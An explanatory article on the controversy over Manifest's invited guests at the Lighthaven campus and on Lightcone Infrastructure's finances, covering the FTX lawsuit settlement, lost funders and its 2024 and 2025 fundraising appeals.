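In the comments under Chen's post, Jason set out a seven-step scale of how an organiser might involve people with objectionable views. At the lowest step, the organiser sells tickets to everyone, including them. Further up, the organiser recruits them, then advertises them as special guests, then gives them a session on an unrelated subject. At the highest step, they speak about the objectionable views themselves. Jason thought organisers should become stricter at each step. Chen's critics and defenders, by contrast, often argued as if the only choice were to welcome someone or ban them.

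Hanania was on the fourth step, as an advertised guest. Lukas Finnveden proposed moving him down to the first, where he could buy a ticket like anyone else but would not be named on the website. By listing someone as a guest, organisers signal that they think the person is worth meeting and that this is a reason to come. Chen's account supports this reading. He chose special guests because he thought attendees would like to meet them, and he gave them badges in a different colour and places at a special dinner. Some also received free tickets or help with travel.

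An invitation of this kind recommends the guest without endorsing their opinions. Chen was entitled to make that recommendation, and others could fairly judge him by it.

Finnveden's proposal also avoids much of the harm that defenders of open debate feared. Richard Ngo, who had been at LessOnline but not at Manifest, strongly opposed attempts to police attendee lists. He argued that people who always obey taboos are seldom original thinkers, that taboos tend to spread because appealing to one is an easy way to win an argument, and that enforcing them drives off people who care about the truth on principle. These are serious reasons not to ban people for their opinions, but much weaker reasons to advertise them, since Hanania could have said the same things as an ordinary attendee.

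Wei Dai, another commenter, questioned whether more openness always helps, because outsiders may stop listening to a community that tolerates enough taboo claims, and then any truths it discovers do little good. Ngo agreed that truth-seeking can go too far and did not want every event to copy Manifest.

### Who stays away

Wildeford would normally have been enthusiastic about Manifest, but he stayed away because of guests like Hanania. Replying under Chen's post, Weinberg accepted that the guest list had kept away someone the organisers would have valued. She rejected his suggestion that the organisers thought being edgy was fun. She wrote that they could have invited Hanania to a dull conference in an ordinary hotel, or invited only the kindest people they knew to sing songs by the fire at Lighthaven.

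A Black attendee named Isa almost stayed away too. At the festival, Isa walked past someone asking Hanania why Black people did so badly "in so many domains", which "did not feel great". But Isa also told a man with a Twitter account like Hanania's what was wrong with it, and he listened. Isa found many of the edgy guests very nice and had fun talking to some of them about other things.

Isa generally prefers places where such conversations can happen, but flinched at how often they are about Black people. Isa felt more able to tolerate this than many reasonable people, including other Black people, and asked readers not to mistake their disgust for a lack of curiosity. The comment scored higher than Chen's post. It supports Chen's hope that meeting in person does some good, but it also shows that Black people bear most of the discomfort.

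This uneven burden is the best argument for treating racism differently from other controversial beliefs. Ben Millwood, commenting on Maniano's review, called racist beliefs exclusionary. Nuclear power is controversial too, he wrote, but debating it doesn't threaten anyone's place at the event. A commenter called River replied that any belief will put somebody off, and that plenty of green activists would avoid a conference with a pro-nuclear speaker. Millwood answered that the beliefs he meant are about the people taking part. A green activist may dislike the speaker's conclusion, but nobody at the conference is discussing whether activists are born less intelligent.

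Nobody knows how many people the guest list kept away or how many it attracted. In the comments under Chen's post, Habryka offered to bet that the choice of speakers explained far less of the crowd's racial mix than the make-up of the forecasting community did. Young added that the crowd at LessOnline was not notably more Black, and he did not think Hanania had been there. The comparison is weak, because the two festivals were a week apart on the same campus and shared many attendees. Habryka may well be right about the crowd as a whole, but the organisers could still have lost people they particularly wanted, as they lost Wildeford.

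### The aftermath and the landlord

The Guardian article didn't much bother Chen, but Maniano's review led to some soul-searching among the organisers. Chen agreed that an anonymous way to report problems might make sense. The 2024 festival had two people attendees could complain to, but Maniano thought that someone upset by a guest might hesitate to approach staff chosen by the people who had invited that guest. Chen stood by every guest the organisers had invited and announced no new rule for invitations. He had not yet decided whether to hold another Manifest, but the festival returned in June 2025.

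One commenter suggested that Manifold publish rules for guests in advance and appoint a panel of three, one each from the left, right and centre, to apply them. The organisers could then stand by their decisions when people got angry. Millwood replied that organisers sometimes learn from public anger that they have made a mistake.

Chen asked critics to blame him rather than Lighthaven. That is mostly fair for Manifest, since Manifold and Manifund chose the guests and Lightcone rented them the campus. But Lightcone ran LessOnline itself, and that event also contributed to Maniano's count of eight. Lightcone is a charity that promotes Lighthaven as a place for improving humanity's long-term future, so its donors can reasonably expect more judgement from it than from a hotel chain.

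By November 2025, the argument over Lightcone's tenants had turned to AI companies. In *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*, a writer at Inkhaven complained that Lighthaven had hosted an event with Sam Altman as a speaker, and that Habryka would let AI companies recruit there if they paid extra. Habryka confirmed the policy but said the extra charge might be three or four times the usual price. He thought a high enough price would almost certainly cost the companies more than they gained.

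The same writer later reported being added to a ban list that Lightcone shares with the organisers of other events on the campus. The writer said the list also includes people barred from attending by restraining orders. Lightcone therefore has some say in who comes to its clients' events, though barring people who may be dangerous is very different from vetting a festival's guests for their opinions.

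## Lighthaven's finances, the FTX lawsuit and the year-end fundraiser

In 2024 Lighthaven cost about $800,000 more to run than its clients paid, and Lightcone's donors had to cover the difference. Lightcone had taken on the hotel when money for AI safety was plentiful. It then lost two of its three largest funders, one of which sued it.

### What the campus cost

In its 2024 appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure estimated that the renovation cost about $6 million, on top of the $16.5 million purchase. Habryka gave an estimate of $7 million to $8 million in a comment under the appeal, but his figure includes $1.2 million for a neighbouring building. The two estimates roughly agree once that amount is subtracted.

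Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype and a major funder of AI safety work, holds Lighthaven's mortgage of about $20 million, $3.5 million of which went to the renovation. Most of the remaining renovation money came from two grantmakers: the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main funder is Tallinn, and Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving.

The interest is $1 million a year, or about 5%. Lightcone is not paying off the principal, so it will probably have to refinance or sell when the loan falls due in about 17 years. Habryka guessed that a buyer who wanted an ordinary hotel might pay only $15 million, which would leave $5 million of the debt uncovered. He thought $20 million was more reasonable, because a buyer could also run it as a conference venue.

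| | 2024 forecast | 2024 result | 2025 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upkeep | $0.8 million | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
| Interest | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Revenue | $1.0 million | $1.8 million | $2.6 million |
| Shortfall | $0.8 million | $0.8 million | none |

In 2024, Lighthaven's upkeep and revenue were each $800,000 above forecast, so the shortfall was the same as forecast. Lightcone presented the year as a success because demand was much higher than expected. That is fair as a description of demand, but the extra business did not reduce the amount donors had to give.

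Habryka expected 2025 to be better because some of the extra spending was one-off. The largest items in the 2025 upkeep budget were cleaners and porters ($320,000) and property tax ($300,000).

The forecast also leaves out the cost of Lightcone's core staff. The 2025 budget included $1.4 million for six people, and Habryka guessed that they would spend about 65% of their time on LessWrong. If the rest of their time went to Lighthaven, the campus would need almost $500,000 more to break even.

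### Splitting the difference

For organisations it already knew, Lightcone set prices by a rule. The client estimated W, the highest price at which it would still choose Lighthaven over its next best option. Lightcone estimated C, the extra cost of hosting the event. The client then paid the midpoint:

P = (C + W) / 2

On average, clients put the value of their event (W) at about twice what it cost Lightcone to host (C). The price was halfway between the two, or about 1.5C, so the event was worth about 1.33 times what the client paid. For example, if an event cost Lightcone $40,000 to host and was worth $80,000 to the client, the client paid $60,000 and each side gained $20,000.

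Lightcone Infrastructure used this ratio to argue that Lighthaven deserved donations. It expected about $2.8 million in revenue over the following 12 months, which would make the events worth about $3.7 million to the clients. Anyone who thought those clients were worth funding should therefore think Lighthaven was too, as long as it cost less than $3.7 million a year. Its expected cost was below that, at about $3.1 million including the core staff's time.

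W is the weak point in the estimate, because clients reported it themselves and paid 50 cents less for every dollar they understated it. The client in the example could have reported $70,000 and saved $5,000. If many clients did this, the true ratio is higher than 1.33. Lightcone also thought its estimate was too low, because many organisers valued the venue more highly after their event.

But the estimate could also be too high. Some clients were friends of Lightcone who knew it was short of money, and they may have named generous figures. Lightcone also applied the ratio to all its clients, though it had asked only the ones it already knew.

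One commenter thought the rule was too generous for an organisation that might go bankrupt, and suggested charging regular clients almost as much as they were willing to pay. Habryka replied that Lightcone had already moved towards ordinary negotiation. He wasn't sure this had won it a larger share, because people have strong feelings about what split is fair. A year later, Lightcone still used the same ratio to value its 2025 events at about $4.1 million. If negotiation had raised prices closer to W, that figure is too high.

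### The FTX grants and the lawsuit

Habryka had never meant Lighthaven to break even, partly because FTX had encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively. In 2022 FTX's grant programme, the Future Fund, gave Lightcone about $4 million. The $1 million hotel deposit, which went to a title company (a firm that holds money while a property sale goes through), brought the total to the $5 million in the Guardian's headline. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its new managers began trying to recover money for its creditors.

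FTX Trading, its sister firm Alameda Research and three related companies filed a lawsuit in the Delaware bankruptcy court on 13 May 2024, according to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). They sued Lightcone, the Center for Applied Rationality, the company that owned the campus, and FTX's foundation.

The main claim was for "fraudulent transfer", which can succeed even if the recipient did nothing wrong. US law lets a bankrupt company's estate recover some payments from the two years before the bankruptcy, including payments the company made while insolvent without getting enough in return. Charities are especially exposed because a donor usually gets nothing of financial value for a grant. In June the two sides agreed to give Lightcone and its co-defendants more time to respond, and later settled.

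A commenter under the appeal asked whether Lightcone had paid back "the loan you stole from FTX". Habryka replied that Lightcone had never controlled the deposit and that FTX had since recovered it. If so, Lightcone didn't steal it. But FTX still helped with the hotel by providing a necessary deposit, and its grants for Lightcone's other work left Lightcone with more of its own money to spend.

Lightcone settled for $1.7 million, which Habryka described as around half of what FTX had given it. Legal fees came to another 15%, or roughly $600,000. The case also took most of his energy for a year.

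Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation provided the whole $1.7 million. They treated $1.29 million as an advance on future grants, and the remaining $410,000 was in effect a gift. Tallinn expected to pay only half of whatever SFF recommended for Lightcone until the withheld half totalled $1.29 million, which would take almost $2.6 million in recommendations. Besides helping Lightcone out of the lawsuit, Tallinn was now its mortgage lender and the main funder of its most important remaining grantmaker.

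### Why Good Ventures stopped paying

Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, pays for many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. By late 2024 it would no longer accept recommendations to fund Lightcone. According to Habryka, it had ruled out projects that did almost any rationalist community building, even as a small part of their work. Lightcone's staff, who had just lost this funding, gave two explanations. Habryka attributed the decision to the damage to Moskovitz's reputation, and another member of the team thought Moskovitz also disliked the work itself.

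Habryka added that none of Lightcone's past funders had come to think less of its cost-effectiveness. Eli Rose, who had worked on Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, wrote in a comment under the appeal that Good Ventures had left this whole area before Open Philanthropy decided whether to keep funding Lightcone, and that he wasn't sure what it would have decided. Rose thought LessWrong had done a lot of good for AI safety, and that giving to Lightcone was a reasonable choice for people who shared its goals. But he suspected that extra money did less at LessWrong than at many other organisations, because users write most of what is on the site. He had no strong view on Lightcone's other projects, which included Lighthaven.

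Habryka very roughly estimated that Lightcone had lost two thirds of its 2022 funding when it lost FTX and Good Ventures as funders, and that the advance from Tallinn would take another sixth, leaving one sixth. Lightcone also could not easily rely on SFF for more, because about half of the people who recommend SFF's grants had to recuse themselves when Lightcone applied, often because they were friends of Lightcone's staff.

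Lightcone had already cut its spending from $8 million a year to $3 million. It got through 2023 with help from individuals, including $1 million each from Vitalik Buterin, who cofounded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and the crypto entrepreneur Jed McCaleb.

### Three million dollars

When the fundraiser opened on 30 November 2024, Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank. It expected its ordinary costs for the next year to exceed its income by $1.9 million. It also owed $1 million in interest, which had been due in early November but which it had arranged to pay in March. The expected shortfall and the interest together came to about $3 million.

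Lightcone set a milestone for each million dollars raised. The first million would cover the late interest and keep the organisation going until May. The second would fund it until the next interest payment in November, and the third would cover that payment and the rest of 2025.

Lightcone offered donors who gave $1,000 a bench on the campus with a plaque. So many people wanted one that Lightcone ran short of benches and doubled the price. A donor who gave $150,000 had a garden named after them.

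Lightcone also tried to show that it was good value for money. Open Philanthropy had asked people doing promising work on AI safety and similar problems what had helped them most. Habryka divided the number of times people named each organisation by its budget. Lightcone received 6.8 mentions per million dollars, just ahead of the careers charity 80,000 Hours at 6.4. He called this "definitely an abuse of numbers". The comparison is not evidence for Lighthaven's value, because the survey covered 2020 to early 2023, too early for the campus to have made much difference.

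The fundraiser closed in January 2025 with just over $2.1 million, and Habryka expected another $100,000 to $200,000 to follow. He warned of difficulties in the coming year, but wrote that raising less than $2 million would probably have meant closing or making very extensive cuts. By his count, Lightcone had about 600 donors that year, which works out at an average of more than $3,000 each. Grants from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund in mid-2025 helped it pay the late interest without borrowing against the neighbouring building.

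### Salaries and bundling

A commenter considering a donation calculated that $1.4 million for six people came to about $230,000 each, and asked whether Lightcone had thought of halving salaries. Habryka replied that staff had already been on about half pay for six to eight months, and that he had given up his own salary entirely and donated about $300,000 at the end of 2023.

The $230,000 also included payroll taxes, insurance, food and office space, and salaries were about 25% lower. Lightcone normally aimed to pay 70% of what its staff could earn in industry. Half pay was about a third of an industry salary, and Habryka expected to lose people if it continued. The $1.4 million was therefore enough to return salaries to normal, which seems reasonable to ask donors for, though this was not explicit in the appeal. The commenter thanked him and planned to donate.

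Other donors wanted to support only part of Lightcone. One valued LessWrong and gave only $500, partly because most of the money seemed to be going to Lighthaven. Another would have recommended Lighthaven to anyone but doubted that LessWrong did any good, and wished Lightcone would split in two.

Habryka told the first donor that this was backwards, because Lighthaven nearly covered its own costs and most of the shortfall came from LessWrong and other projects. But he left out the late interest payment. A colleague who included it, along with some staff time, calculated that just under half the money would go to the campus. The donor doubled the gift after reading both replies. The final figures were close to the colleague's estimate. Of the $3.1 million in donations that Lightcone used in 2025, $1.4 million covered Lighthaven's shortfall and its late interest.

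Lightcone did not let donors choose between LessWrong and the campus, and Habryka had a good argument that the choice would be meaningless. If Lightcone already plans to spend $1 million on LessWrong and receives $500,000 marked for LessWrong, it can move $500,000 of its other money to the campus. Failing to pay the mortgage would also disrupt the website, because the same organisation runs both. That is also a drawback for donors who only want to keep the website going, since they carry the risk of a $20 million property loan.

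### The results for 2025 and the next appeal

Lighthaven fell about $400,000 short of breaking even in 2025. It took in about $3.2 million, against a forecast of $2.6 million, but Lightcone Infrastructure reported costs of $3.6 million, including interest. For the second year in a row, revenue beat the forecast but higher costs offset the gain. Upkeep was expected to stay at $1.6 million but rose to about $2.6 million. Roughly $300,000 of the shortfall was property tax, and Lightcone had applied for an exemption that would refund it.

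Lightcone neither made nor lost much money on its own events. LessOnline barely broke even in 2024, and one staff member thought it had lost money once staff time was counted. In 2025 it made between $50,000 and $100,000. Inkhaven cost Lightcone about $50,000, mostly in rent it could have charged other clients that November.

The campus was also about to lose much of its business from MATS, its biggest client, which was moving its summer programme to its own space. MATS had paid about $1.2 million in 2025, more than a third of the campus's revenue. It paid less per day than almost any other client, so Habryka thought Lighthaven would eventually earn more without it. But he expected revenue to grow by only $100,000 to $200,000 in 2026, and he asked readers to help fill the empty summer weeks.

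In December 2025 Lightcone had less than a month's money in the bank. It needed about $2 million to continue as before in 2026. If it raised less than $1.4 million and could not get firm promises of more, Habryka expected to shut Lightcone down and sell Lighthaven. The FTX settlement was still costing it money. SFF had agreed to add 25% to donations, up to a limit, but the repayments to Tallinn cut this to 12.5%.

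Lightcone's new appeal quoted some of its critics. Mikhail Samin advised against giving because he thought that Habryka put personal conflicts above shared goals and that LessWrong could run on much less than Lightcone spends. A commenter agreed about the cost and thought a site of that size could run on a tenth or even a hundredth of the money. Habryka replied that ready-made forum software with no moderators would be cheap, but that forums run this way had been declining for decades. Hosting and software subscriptions made up only $120,000 of the 2025 budget, so the disagreement is about how many people LessWrong needs.

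Another critic argued that people should not donate to an "impartial event venue" that rents to AI companies. Habryka answered that Lighthaven is not impartial, since it seeks out clients whose work he values and charges others more. The critic pointed out that in 2024 Habryka had spoken only of a fair price "and maybe somewhat more as a tax". Habryka said his policy had not changed, but few readers of the earlier remark would have expected the "potentially enormous" premiums he now described.

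One sympathetic donor used made-up numbers to explain why they preferred to fund policy work. Suppose there are ten kinds of AI safety work, each worth one point, and Lightcone makes all of them 20% better. A donation to Lightcone is then worth two points, which is more than the average project but less than good policy work, worth five. On this view, giving to Lightcone makes more sense for people who don't know which kind of work is best than for people who think they do.

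A donor who had given $100,000 the year before decided not to give again. The donor admired the team but was unenthusiastic about most of its recent projects, and would have liked someone else to take over Lighthaven and one or two people to keep LessWrong running while the rest started something new. A Lightcone staff member replied that often only one or two of the core team were focusing on LessWrong anyway, and that the team had considered cutting back to basic maintenance but kept deciding against it.
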